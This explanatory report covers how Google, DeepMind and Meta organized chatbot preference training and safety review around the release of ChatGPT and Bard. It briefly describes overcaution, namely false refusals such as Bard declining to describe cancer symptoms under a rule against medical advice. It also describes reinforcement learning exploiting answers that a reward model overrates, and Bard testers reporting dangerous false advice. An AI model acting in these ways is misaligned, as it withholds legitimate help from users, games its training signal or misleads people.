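# How Google and Meta reorganized chat-model training after ChatGPT, and what it did to the role of safety researchers

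## What is preference training, and who did it at Google, DeepMind and Meta before ChatGPT?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini start as language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. At that stage, a model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, known as post-training. A large part of post-training is preference training, in which people compare several answers and the developer trains the model to give answers more like the ones they prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

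OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success led Google and Meta, both much larger companies, to reorganize the teams that do preference training. Google declared a "code red", had a product team build a rival called Bard, and in April 2023 merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. In February 2023, Meta created GenAI, a group responsible for shipping products rather than for research findings. GenAI took over the Llama language models from FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab. Because preference training is also one of the main tools for making a chatbot safe, these moves affected how directly safety researchers were involved in the training.

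### How preference training works

Researchers developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to summarizing text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended it to almost any kind of instruction in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and named the result InstructGPT. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way. The teaching text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still introduces RLHF through InstructGPT.

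The work begins with example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI as raters, the common term for people who write, compare or grade model answers. They wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers or from the raters themselves. OpenAI then trained its GPT-3 model to imitate the replies. Safety researchers can already influence the model a good deal at this stage by choosing the prompts, since a model trained without questions about self-harm gets no example of how to answer one. The choice of raters matters too, and Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants partly on how well they recognized harmful outputs.

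Next, the model produces several answers to the same prompt and a rater ranks them. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, and they worked through about 33,000 prompts. Developers ask for comparisons because people are inconsistent when they score answers on an absolute scale. What counts as "better" depends on the rater guidelines, the written rules for which answers to prefer and which to mark as unacceptable. OpenAI's raters had detailed instructions and a shared chat room for questions, but they still agreed with one another only 72.6 percent of the time. Researchers had agreed with one another no more often in an earlier summarization project.

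Raters cannot judge every answer that a model produces during training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their verdicts. It reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. Take a pair in which the rater preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. The loss, meaning the error that training tries to shrink, is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

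The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that a rater would prefer $y_w$. Ouyang and colleagues average this loss over all the pairs from one prompt.

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets. One answer explains the interaction and suggests asking a pharmacist, and the other declines to discuss medicines. The reward model currently scores them 1.5 and 0.5. If the rater prefers the informative answer, the gap is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31, so training changes little. If the guidelines forbid medical advice, the rater has to prefer the refusal. The gap is then −1, $\sigma(-1)$ is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training now raises the refusal's score and lowers the informative answer's, almost three times as strongly as it pushed the other way in the first case. Only a line in the guidelines differs between the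 two cases. Google and DeepMind both had rules against medical advice in 2022. A critic of such rules would call the outcome a false refusal, meaning a refusal to answer a harmless request.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become likelier. Left alone, this process tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

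$$\text{reward} = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that a model gives answer $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model in training is now 20 times as likely as the starting model to give the informative ibuprofen answer, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 and the answer's score drops from 1.5 to 1.2. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), the penalty also keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since its scores are unreliable for other text.

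A developer can also train one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, then combine their scores in a weighted sum. Meta's product group later trained two reward models for Llama 2-Chat. The weighting determines how much helpfulness the developer will trade for caution, and it is part of the training setup, so people outside the training team can't directly change it. OpenAI did not split the reward for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers left the harder design decisions for later.

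After training, testers can deliberately try to make the model misbehave, which is called red teaming. Their findings can be used to revise the prompts, the guidelines or the reward. Reviewers outside the product team may also hold a launch review. They need the authority to block the release, but they don't need access to the training.

### Three groups of safety researchers

People who work on chatbot safety belong to at least three professions. Alignment researchers study how to make a model do what its developers intend, including future models whose work people could not easily check. Responsible-AI staff study social harms, especially bias and unequal treatment. Trust-and-safety and policy staff write and enforce the content rules for a company's products. These groups can work on different parts of preference training. An alignment researcher may design the reward model, while a policy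 specialist is more likely to write the guidelines or take part in the launch review.

At OpenAI, alignment researchers ran the whole process. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as a joint project of the company's Alignment team, under Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike. The arrangements at Google and Meta were more complicated in 2022.

### Filtering answers and training the model

Google described its chatbot LaMDA in January 2022. Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August, and in September DeepMind, then a separate lab under Google's parent company, Alphabet, presented Sparrow. Only Sparrow went through preference training in the strict sense. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) observe in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* that Google and Meta collected no comparisons between answers and used no reinforcement learning for LaMDA and BlenderBot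 3. The two companies used safety judgments mainly to filter answers that the models had already drafted.

In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) first derived a list of safety objectives from Google's published AI Principles. The objectives cover risks of harm, unjust treatment of groups, and misinformation. They specifically rule out investment advice, medical claims, slurs, and anything a reader could take as a position for or against a political candidate. Crowdworkers then held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, totaling about 48,000 turns. Some chatted naturally, some raised sensitive subjects, and some tried to make the model violate the objectives. Three other crowdworkers checked each reply, which counted as safe only if, for every objective, at least two of the three saw no violation.

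Google trained LaMDA to predict these labels for its own draft answers. In use, the model drafts several candidates, discards any whose predicted safety falls below a threshold, and ranks the rest by quality, with a weight of three on whether the answer makes sense and one each on whether it is specific and interesting. Safety has no weight in the ranking, so a candidate that barely passes the threshold is not ranked lower for it. Google also used the safety and quality predictors to pick 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million turns in the original training data, and trained LaMDA to imitate them.

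Without this extra training, larger models were hardly safer than small ones. The training improved them a lot, but their replies still fell well short of the crowdworkers' own. Thoppilan and colleagues list several weaknesses, including one that affects who controls the result. They had merged all the objectives into a single safety score, which left little room to weight one against another. They also wrote the objectives for a US setting.

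Meta's researchers relied on filters even more heavily. For *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) took OPT-175B, a language model Meta had already published, and trained it on public dialogue datasets. One dataset taught it to recover gracefully after an offensive remark. A separate classifier and a keyword list checked the user's messages, as well as each reply before the user saw it. If either flagged a message, the bot changed the subject. Meta's researchers had trained safety into the previous version of the model, but they switched to a separate classifier because their tests suggested it was safer and left the bot just as engaging.

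They had also looked at ways to learn from feedback, and the results may help explain why they had not taken up preference training. In one experiment with the older BlenderBot 2, crowdworkers rated 33.2 percent of its answers as good. Ranking candidate answers using simple good-or-bad ratings raised the share to 36.1 percent. Corrections to particular parts of the system, such as a better search query, raised it to 42 percent, and BlenderBot 3 used those corrections. Shuster and colleagues did not test pairwise comparisons with reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show how well OpenAI's method would have worked.

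On the public website, users flagged 0.16 percent of the largest model's messages as rude or inappropriate, or about 15 of 9,197. This is weak evidence of safety, because users gave feedback of any kind on only about 7 percent of messages. In a harder test, researchers sent hostile and unsafe messages to the same model without its filters, and automatic tools flagged 27.8 percent of its replies. Meta planned to train later versions on the public's reactions, which would in effect have made users the raters, with no guidelines to follow. The team knew that trolls could make such training worse. In a benchmark where half the contributors were trolls, ordinary training led to an error rate of 31 percent, and the best method for detecting trolls cut it to 12 percent.

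DeepMind made safety part of the reward it used to train Sparrow. Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening", and gave raters two kinds of task. In one, raters picked the best of several possible answers. In the other, they received a single rule, tried to talk the model into breaking it, and reported whether they had succeeded. The team used data from the first task to train a preference reward model, and data from the second to train a rule reward model that estimates the probability that Sparrow has broken a given rule. During reinforcement learning, they put both scores on a common scale and added them, along with small rewards for valid and concise answers. They also penalized drift from the starting model, which kept Sparrow from collapsing onto one high-scoring reply.

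Because the two scores were separate, the team could test the effect of leaving one out. Training on preferences alone made answers much more popular with raters, but the model broke rules more often. When the team added the rule model and conversations from red teaming, violations fell and raters still clearly preferred the new model to the one it started from. When testers tried to make the finished system break a particular rule, it did so in 8 percent of conversations. When it cited web pages to support a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78 percent of the time. This is one system from one lab, and the rules include fairly mild offenses such as claiming to have feelings. Even so, it is good evidence that training on people's general preferences is not enough to make a model safe, and that developers have to ask for safety separately.

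The wording of the request also matters. DeepMind compared specific rules with one general rule against harmful statements. Raters agreed with each other more when they judged specific rules (0.53 against 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and a classifier trained on specific rules detected violations better. But at least 19 of the 566 conversations that targeted the general rule turned up harms that no specific rule covered.

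Sparrow's training did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect that this was partly due to how they had organized the rating. They had collected less data on distressing rules to spare the raters, and many of the raters who chose between answers had never done the rule task, so they may have rewarded rule-breaking without knowing it. Reinforcement learning also increased bias. On one test of stereotyped answers, where 0 is balanced and 1 means every answer follows the stereotype, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10. Rules for catching individual bad sentences miss bias that emerges only as a pattern across many acceptable ones.

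### What the author lists show

The Sparrow paper gives unusual detail on who did what, and every author worked at DeepMind. Amelia Glaese and Nat McAleese led the technical work and, with colleagues, built the reward models. The paper credits Laura Weidinger, William Isaac, Lisa Anne Hendricks, John Mellor, Maribeth Rauh and Iason Gabriel with "sociotechnical" work, which included curating the rules. Rauh also worked on the reinforcement learning, Weidinger and Mellor helped design the rating experiments, and Hendricks supervised the project with Geoffrey Irving and McAleese. The team hoped dialogue would eventually help people supervise models whose work they could not check unaided, which is a goal of alignment research. Alignment researchers and specialists in social harm worked in one team, on the same training run. The team also consulted an in-house legal expert on the rules about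 legal, financial and medical advice.

The LaMDA paper lists about 60 authors under a single affiliation, "Google". Marian Croak, who ran the company's responsible-AI organization, appears near the end of the list. The appendix credits the safety objectives to a research team with varied disciplinary and cultural backgrounds, but does not list individual contributions. The acknowledgements include Sissie Hsiao, the executive who later ran Bard. At Meta, all but one of BlenderBot 3's authors give only "Meta AI" as their affiliation, a label that covered FAIR and other teams. They thank Emily Dinan, a colleague, for advice on safety and the release, and they based the release decision on a framework that Dinan and others had published a year earlier. Meta accordingly let anyone download the two smaller models and gave the largest only to researchers who applied for it.

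Such lists show who received credit, but not who could have stopped a release, whose rule lost an argument, or who reported to whom. Croak's name on the LaMDA paper could equally mean that her staff wrote the safety objectives or that she lent her support as a senior manager. Trust-and-safety and policy staff hardly appear in the three papers, but this proves little because people in those jobs seldom publish research. The raters, whose judgments all this training depends on, are not named. To find out who had authority, one has to look at how the companies organized their staff.

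### Responsible-AI staff at Google and Meta

Google's arrangement in 2022 resulted from a crisis. Timnit Gebru, who led the company's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. According to *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the paper criticized large language models, including Google's own BERT, and executives asked Gebru to retract it or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. More than 2,600 employees signed a letter supporting her.

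In February 2021 Google put its responsible-AI teams under Croak, a vice president of engineering who had worked on the reliability of Google's sites. Grant and Bass (2021) report in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* that she answered to Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI. Her new center took charge of the Ethical AI team and coordinated research on fairness and bias across ten teams. Google had already locked Mitchell out of its corporate network, and it dismissed her the day after announcing Croak's appointment, after investigating whether she had copied documents about Gebru's departure. Dean apologized to staff for how the company had handled Gebru's exit and announced new policies.

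In the video announcing her appointment, Croak asked, "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" Anyone who writes rater guidelines has to answer that question, and LaMDA's safety objectives, published eleven months later, were one answer. Formally, the reorganization gave responsible-AI staff a vice president and a direct line into Google's AI research organization. It came after the team had lost its two leaders in a conflict that began with criticism of the technology behind LaMDA. Those who remained may well have drawn conclusions about how far criticism could go, but neither account of the affair has evidence of this.

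Meta, by contrast, broke up its central AI division. That division, Meta AI, had housed FAIR, the Responsible AI team and two groups that built AI into products. On June 2, 2022, Meta (2022) announced a "new decentralized organizational structure". According to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, also from DeepLearning.AI, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth argued that the central division had made it hard to turn research into products. FAIR moved to Reality Labs, which makes virtual-reality headsets. Responsible AI moved to Social Impact, which builds tools for nonprofits on Meta's platforms. A third team, AI for Product, joined product engineering; The Decoder says it worked on security and content recommendations, which is close to trust-and-safety work. Jerome Pesenti, who had run AI at the company since 2018, left. Joelle Pineau, one of FAIR's leaders, took on a small central team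 to assess progress across the company.

When BlenderBot 3 appeared two months later, the researchers who had built it and the company's Responsible AI team reported to different divisions, neither of which had chatbots as its business. Responsible AI does not seem to have been much concerned with chatbots. The examples in Meta's *Responsible AI*, an overview of the team's work, are about fairness in recommendation systems, more inclusive datasets, and ways to measure bias without collecting private data. The safety advice on BlenderBot 3 had come from within the research group.

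Meta also had a team, Responsible Innovation, whose job was to consider the possible downsides of its products. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, reported on September 9 that the company had cut the team, a year after one of its vice presidents had praised it. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three months later.

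## What did Google's code red change about who built Bard and who could stop it?

By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, Google had put LaMDA through many internal reviews and let only a few outsiders try it. Sixteen weeks later, Google opened Bard to the public. In between, executives put a product team in charge of Bard and told the company's AI launch reviewers to support it. The reviewers lost much of their power to stop a release. It is harder to tell whether safety researchers also lost influence over how Google trained the model, because journalists wrote mostly about the launch.

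### Launch review in 2022

Google's main launch reviewers belonged to Responsible Innovation, a team under Jen Gennai, who had helped write the company's AI Principles. The team was separate from Marian Croak's responsible-AI researchers. Google's 2022 post *An update on our work in responsible innovation* describes the review process. A product team could request a review before launch. The reviewers rated the risk to people and society and worked with the team on any medium or high risks. They then approved the launch, approved it with conditions, or withheld approval.

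A panel of senior executives called the Advanced Technology Review Council made the final decision on any application that might affect several products. Its members included Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, and Kent Walker, the chief legal officer and president of global affairs, according to a January 2023 New York Times article reprinted by Deccan Herald. Google wanted chatbot features in more than one product, so the council would probably have made the final decision on Bard even under the old rules.

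Google's documents differ on how much the reviewers' verdict counted. A short summary of the review process says reviewers decide whether to pursue an application. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) calls their verdict "launch guidance" and says most projects are approved if the team follows the reviewers' suggestions. It also says reviewers should weigh the harm of not launching, for instance when a medical tool could help patients.

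Most teams did not have to request an ethics review, though every project had to undergo a privacy review, according to Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (January 2024). Two employees also told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were mostly optional, in an article Insurance Journal republished as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). They listed a few exceptions, including research papers, Google Cloud products, and research on sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children.

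The reviewers still had real influence. According to Wired, they stopped the release of image generators and voice-synthesis tools that could have been used to make deepfakes. Google's report describes one such case, the image generator Imagen. Reviewers saw many risks in pictures of people, from deepfakes to pornography, and Google blocked the model from producing any, even in internal tests. Employees complained, partly because other companies' models could do it. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that an existing classifier could pick out the photorealistic ones, so Google relaxed the rule to allow pictures of people whose faces weren't photorealistic. It still didn't release Imagen to the public, partly because the model favored lighter skin and matched professions to gender stereotypes.

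Google treated its chatbots similarly. LaMDA had gone through eleven reviews by the end of 2022, and outsiders could use it only in AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out experiments. Google had judged an earlier chatbot, Meena, too risky to release in 2020, according to a New York Times article republished by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

During 2022 Google also moved Responsible Innovation into its Office of Compliance and Integrity and described the move as a sign that its governance was maturing. OODA Loop, drawing on Wired's reporting, places that office in the global affairs division. The reviewers therefore worked in a division whose president, Walker, sat on the council that had the final say.

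### The code red

At a company meeting in December, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity by holding LaMDA back. According to Entrepreneur, Dean answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, but wanted to get such models into products.

Chief executive Sundar Pichai was already changing the company's plans. The Advanced Technology Review Council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release to review Google's AI projects. By late December management had declared a "code red". Grant and Metz of the New York Times, who obtained a memo and an audio recording, reported that Google had reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to work on developing and releasing AI products until the company's conference in May.

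The reassignment could have increased Trust and Safety staff's influence, because people on a product team can shape a model while it is still in training, which outside reviewers rarely can. It could also have reduced their influence, because people who join a team take on its deadline and are no longer independent in judging whether the product is ready. Grant and Metz do not report what the reassigned staff did, so it's hard to know which effect was larger.

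Google put Sissie Hsiao, a product vice president, in charge of building a rival to ChatGPT. Wired later reported that she had 100 days and a team of about 100 people. Researchers were still involved. Eli Collins, a vice president of research, co-signed the announcement of Bard's release with Hsiao, and Zoubin Ghahramani, another research vice president, spoke to the press about it.

Walker met the executives on the review council, told them that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI, and asked them to fast-track projects. The Times article in Communications Today relies on a recording of Gennai, who attended the meeting, describing it to her staff. In her retelling, Walker called AI "the company priority" and then said, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some of the executives replied that they would maintain safety standards. The recording is good evidence of what Gennai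 told her team but weaker evidence of Walker's exact words, and even in her version he asked for concerns before he asked for agreement. Still, reviewers who heard this from their manager would have had little doubt that the company wanted them to agree.

In December Gennai also told her team that it might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scored its products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for the public. Products still had to score 100 percent on child safety, but Gennai said they might not need 99 percent on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, and that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch.

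The Bloomberg article reporting the remark, republished in Insurance Journal, does not explain how Google calculated the scores. If a score is the share of test questions on which a product behaves acceptably, a chatbot tested on 1,000 questions could fail 10 at a threshold of 99 percent and 200 at 80 percent. If it is the share of checklist items completed, the same numbers mean something quite different. Gennai was also speaking loosely, and Bloomberg does not say that Google formally adopted the lower figure. Still, Gennai, who was in charge of the reviewers, was clearly preparing them to accept more bias in exchange for speed, while keeping the strictest category unchanged.

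A lower threshold can also affect training. A team that needs to reach only 80 percent can stop collecting examples and adjusting the reward much sooner than one that has to reach 99. Launch reviewers can therefore influence training without taking part in it, by setting the standard the model has to meet. None of the reports on Bard shows whether this happened.

Slides that the New York Times saw in January showed that Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and considered copyright, privacy and antitrust the main risks. According to Deccan Herald, the standards depended on the product. For a demonstration of a search engine with chatbot features, the priorities were accurate facts, safety and the removal of misinformation. For other products, Google would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output without necessarily preventing it, for example by blocking certain words.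 The Times also reported that the slides described a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", which pushed the staff who check fairness and ethics to approve AI technology more quickly. Teams developing AI would find ways to conduct their own reviews. Such reviews may well find faults, but they lack the independence that makes a launch review useful.

Later that month Alphabet announced about 12,000 job cuts. The responsible-AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programs. The company had counted more than 200 people working full-time on responsible AI practices in 2022, so three is a small number, but losing the head of governance could matter more than the number of people lost.

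### Building and testing Bard

On February 6, Pichai (2023) announced Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey* and opened it to "trusted testers". Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA that needed much less computing power, so Google could serve more users and collect more feedback. Pichai promised that Google would combine this feedback with internal testing to meet "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness".

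In a promotional clip, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Another telescope had taken one almost two decades earlier. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value. *Google Employees Have to Fix Bard's Bad Responses After 'Botched' Rollout* (Breen, 2023) reports that employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched".

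Google responded by asking its whole workforce for help. Pichai asked employees to spend two to four hours each testing Bard, according to VKTR. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Search, asked them to rewrite bad answers on subjects they knew well. Employees received a page of dos and don'ts, and those who wrote corrections could earn a badge for their internal profiles, according to a CNBC report relayed by 9to5Google. Search Engine Land reports that employees were told to give some sensitive answers a thumbs-down instead of rewriting them.

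This resembles the first step of InstructGPT's training, but OpenAI had screened the people who wrote its example answers. Google invited anyone on its staff to contribute, and also used contract raters to grade Bard's answers. Employees with expertise could correct errors that a contractor might miss, but Google had not chosen them for their ability to recognize harm. Whoever wrote the page of instructions directly influenced what Bard learned.

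By March 21, about 80,000 employees had helped test Bard, according to a memo from Pichai that Newsio (2023) published. The Bloomberg article quotes one tester who called Bard "a pathological liar". Another reported that when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message asking Google not to launch Bard because it was "worse than useless". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

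These are individual complaints, and Bloomberg does not report how often Bard gave such answers. But they show that Google's leaders had plenty of warning about its faults. The 80,000 testers could report problems but could not stop the release, because they had no part in the decision.

Google also trained Bard with RLHF, which it had not used for LaMDA in 2022, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* (2023), a reprint from MIT Technology Review. Google shared few other technical details, so it is unclear who built the reward model or how much weight they gave to safety.

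Google released Bard on March 21 to people in the United States and Britain who joined a waiting list. Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, called it "an early experiment" and showed a mistake it had made. The product was rather cautious. Google capped the length of conversations because chatbots tend to behave more strangely as a conversation goes on. Bard usually offered several drafts of an answer so that users would not take any one as authoritative, and a button below the chat sent them to Google Search to check the facts. It refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail or to describe the signs of cancer, and Jack Krawczyk, a senior product director, said that "Bard is not a doctor."

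The cancer answer was arguably a false refusal. It also closely matches the ban on medical claims in LaMDA's safety objectives, so at least one of the old rules seems to have survived the move to a product team. This does not prove that the same people were still writing the rules, since a product executive or a company lawyer might have wanted this one just as much.

### The disputed risk evaluation

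In March, shortly before the release, two reviewers from Gennai's team submitted an evaluation recommending that Google block Bard's launch. They believed that Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements and was not ready despite its safeguards. Gennai then changed their document. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that she removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg, also citing people familiar with the matter, reported that she "overruled" an evaluation that found Bard not ready because it could cause harm.

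Gennai told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. By this account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and escalated the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They approved a limited experimental launch, with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google has since said that no team with a role in approving launches advised against the release.

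Both sides agree that the reviewers evaluated Bard, Gennai edited the result, and more senior people approved the launch. Gennai doesn't deny in either statement that the two reviewers wanted to block the launch. She objects that it wasn't their role to make such a recommendation.

The accounts do conflict over how severe the risks were. The Times's sources say that Gennai made Bard look safer than the reviewers had, while she says she made the list of risks longer. They could both be partly right. She could have added new risks while lowering the rating of others, and the reviewers could have thought she was playing down a danger when she thought she was correcting a false assumption. Only comparing the two versions of the document could settle this, and Google has not published them.

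The accounts of who overruled the reviewers conflict less than they seem to. Gennai could remove a recommendation from her team's document, and senior leaders could approve a launch. Both may have happened, and either would have been enough to defeat the reviewers. But it matters a great deal whether the leaders knew that two people who had examined Bard wanted to stop it. Gennai says she sent them the risks, but does not say she sent them the recommendation. If it never reached them, they approved Bard without hearing the reviewers' main conclusion.

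Google's statement that no team advised against the release could still be true. The recommendation to stop came from two reviewers, and after Gennai edited their document, the team's official advice no longer included it. Google could also argue that Responsible Innovation had no role in approving experiments. But that fits poorly with the company's own account from a few months earlier, in which reviewers could withhold approval and gave "launch guidance" on AI products. LaMDA's earlier app was also an experiment, and it had needed several reviews.

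The sources are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both newspapers, so the agreement between the two articles is not necessarily independent confirmation. But Gennai's own explanation is enough to establish the most important change. Google did review Bard, but by her account the reviewers could only describe its risks, not recommend against releasing it, because Google called it an "experiment." Employees also told Bloomberg that leaders chose the word because they thought the public might forgive an experimental product's faults. Margaret Mitchell, the former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, called the label "a PR trick" that lets large companies reach millions of people without being accountable for what goes wrong.

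Google gave the Times a different account, saying it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates. If so, the reviewers and other critics helped make the launch smaller and more cautious than it might otherwise have been, though they could not stop it.

### Employees who wanted Google to move faster

Many people at Google disagreed with the reviewers. In the Bloomberg article, product and engineering staff blame the public commitment to ethics for the company's slowness. One former employee said that before the code red, engineers struggled even to get access to Google's most advanced models, and often tried ideas on other companies' models first. Others thought the public should get new technology as early as possible, because feedback would improve it faster. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw "some positive changes"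 in the code red.

The argument about feedback has some merit for a chatbot, because preference training depends on realistic questions and a company's own employees probably ask different things from the public. But an early release also exposes the public to the errors that the feedback is supposed to fix. A later correction doesn't help a user who has already followed bad advice about scuba diving. Google compromised by starting with a waiting list and a limited product, which reduced the number of people at risk but didn't make any single answer safer.

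Some employees also believed that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. One who had tested it told Vox that it was "definitely more dull" than other chatbots, and that it would state falsehoods but "doesn't go off the rails". This was a real advantage, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot had produced some very strange replies in long conversations that February. It does not answer the reviewers' concern about inaccurate and dangerous statements, though, because a dull chatbot can still give deadly diving advice.

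### Blocking a launch and influencing the training

The strongest evidence in the press reports is that reviewers lost power to block a release. Workers told Bloomberg that Google had instructed safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them. Together with Walker's message and Gennai's explanation of the Bard evaluation, this is convincing evidence that reviewers had less authority in March 2023 than a year before. The loss was smaller than it would have been at a company with mandatory reviews, because most Google teams could already skip the process and executives already had the final say on the biggest projects.

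There is much less evidence about training. Nobody in these accounts says that Google shut safety staff out of writing instructions for raters, choosing the training questions or designing the reward. In a Korean-language post from April, *멈추지 않는 바드의 발전*, Google senior vice president Manyika (2023) describes an internal red team of product experts and social scientists who looked for errors, unfairness and possible harm in Bard. He says Google used their findings to keep improving the product, and he thanks colleagues in Google Research and Responsible AI for their work on it. This is a company's description of its own product, and it gives no example of a finding that changed the training, but it suggests that safety staff still had a way to influence Bard after they had lost the argument over its release.

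This kind of influence depends on whether the product team listens. Ethics staff told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile. Google had isolated the teams working on new AI features from one another, which made it hard for other employees to see what they were building. It had also introduced stricter rules for internal discussion groups. The company said the rules were meant to reduce toxicity, but several employees saw them as a way to police criticism. A safety specialist on the Bard team might hardly have noticed these changes, but one elsewhere in the company would have found it harder to learn about a problem in time to get it fixed.

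The Bard team kept growing after the launch, to several hundred people. The Information reported later in 2023 that the team's managers urged staff to work at "Bard speed". Legal reviews of new features could be finished the day they began, and a feature that might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week. Some staff found the pace startling, and others found it invigorating.

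## Did chat training at Google end up in a product group or in the research lab?

Chat training formally ended up in the research lab. In April 2023, a month after opening Bard to the public, Google merged its two AI labs into Google DeepMind and assigned the new unit to build its next models. The chatbot stayed with Sissie Hsiao's product team until October 2024, when that team joined the lab too. Since August 2026, a single executive has run the models, the research and the app. By then the lab had taken on so much product work that "research lab" no longer described it very well. Google also moved its safety staff several times in these years, first closer to the people who build the models and later, in part, away from them.

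### What the merger joined

Google Brain was part of Google Research and was based in Mountain View, California. DeepMind was based in London. On April 20, 2023, Google combined them into Google DeepMind under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Jeff Dean, who had run Google's AI research, became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and what remained of Google Research. Dean's first project was a series of multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, that Google later named Gemini.

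Alphabet had already begun to treat DeepMind as part of its main business. It used to list the lab under "Other Bets", its category for investments with less immediate impact. Fortune (2023) reports that Alphabet counted DeepMind among its corporate costs from 2023 because its other businesses were using the lab's technology.

In their messages to staff, the two chief executives promised both speed and responsibility. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *Google DeepMind* that the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" and help Google build its systems more safely. Hassabis (2023) wrote in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that building general AI safely required "greater speed" and simpler decisions. On this view, speed and safety hardly compete, but Google's launch reviewers had seen them conflict over the previous four months.

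The concrete changes mostly helped Google work faster and build products. The lab would draw on Google's computing power. Eli Collins, who had co-signed the announcement of Bard's release, joined Hassabis's leadership team as vice president of product. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had spoken to the press about Bard, joined the research leadership under Koray Kavukcuoglu, a longtime DeepMind researcher. Kavukcuoglu would also lead a new scientific board to oversee the unit's research. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis announced a similar board for safety. This suggests that the reorganization was not designed to address safety, although DeepMind did bring its own safety researchers into the merger.

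Responsible-AI research stayed outside the lab, in Google Research, which now reported to James Manyika, the senior vice president for technology and society. Before the merger, Dean oversaw both the Brain researchers and Marian Croak's responsible-AI center. Afterwards, Pichai was the only executive with authority over both groups, so if a fairness researcher and a model builder could not settle a disagreement about Gemini themselves, it had to go to the head of the company.

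The merger was also slow to take effect. Researchers kept working on separate continents, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times. People familiar with the matter said this complicated decision-making and frustrated staff in both places.

### The lab's model and the product team's app

Hsiao's Bard team was not part of the merger and remained in Prabhakar Raghavan's Knowledge & Information division, which makes Search, Maps and Google's advertising products. In December 2023 Bard began to run on a Gemini model, and in February 2024 Google renamed the chatbot Gemini too. Google DeepMind was responsible for the Gemini models, while Hsiao's team was responsible for the app through which most people used them.

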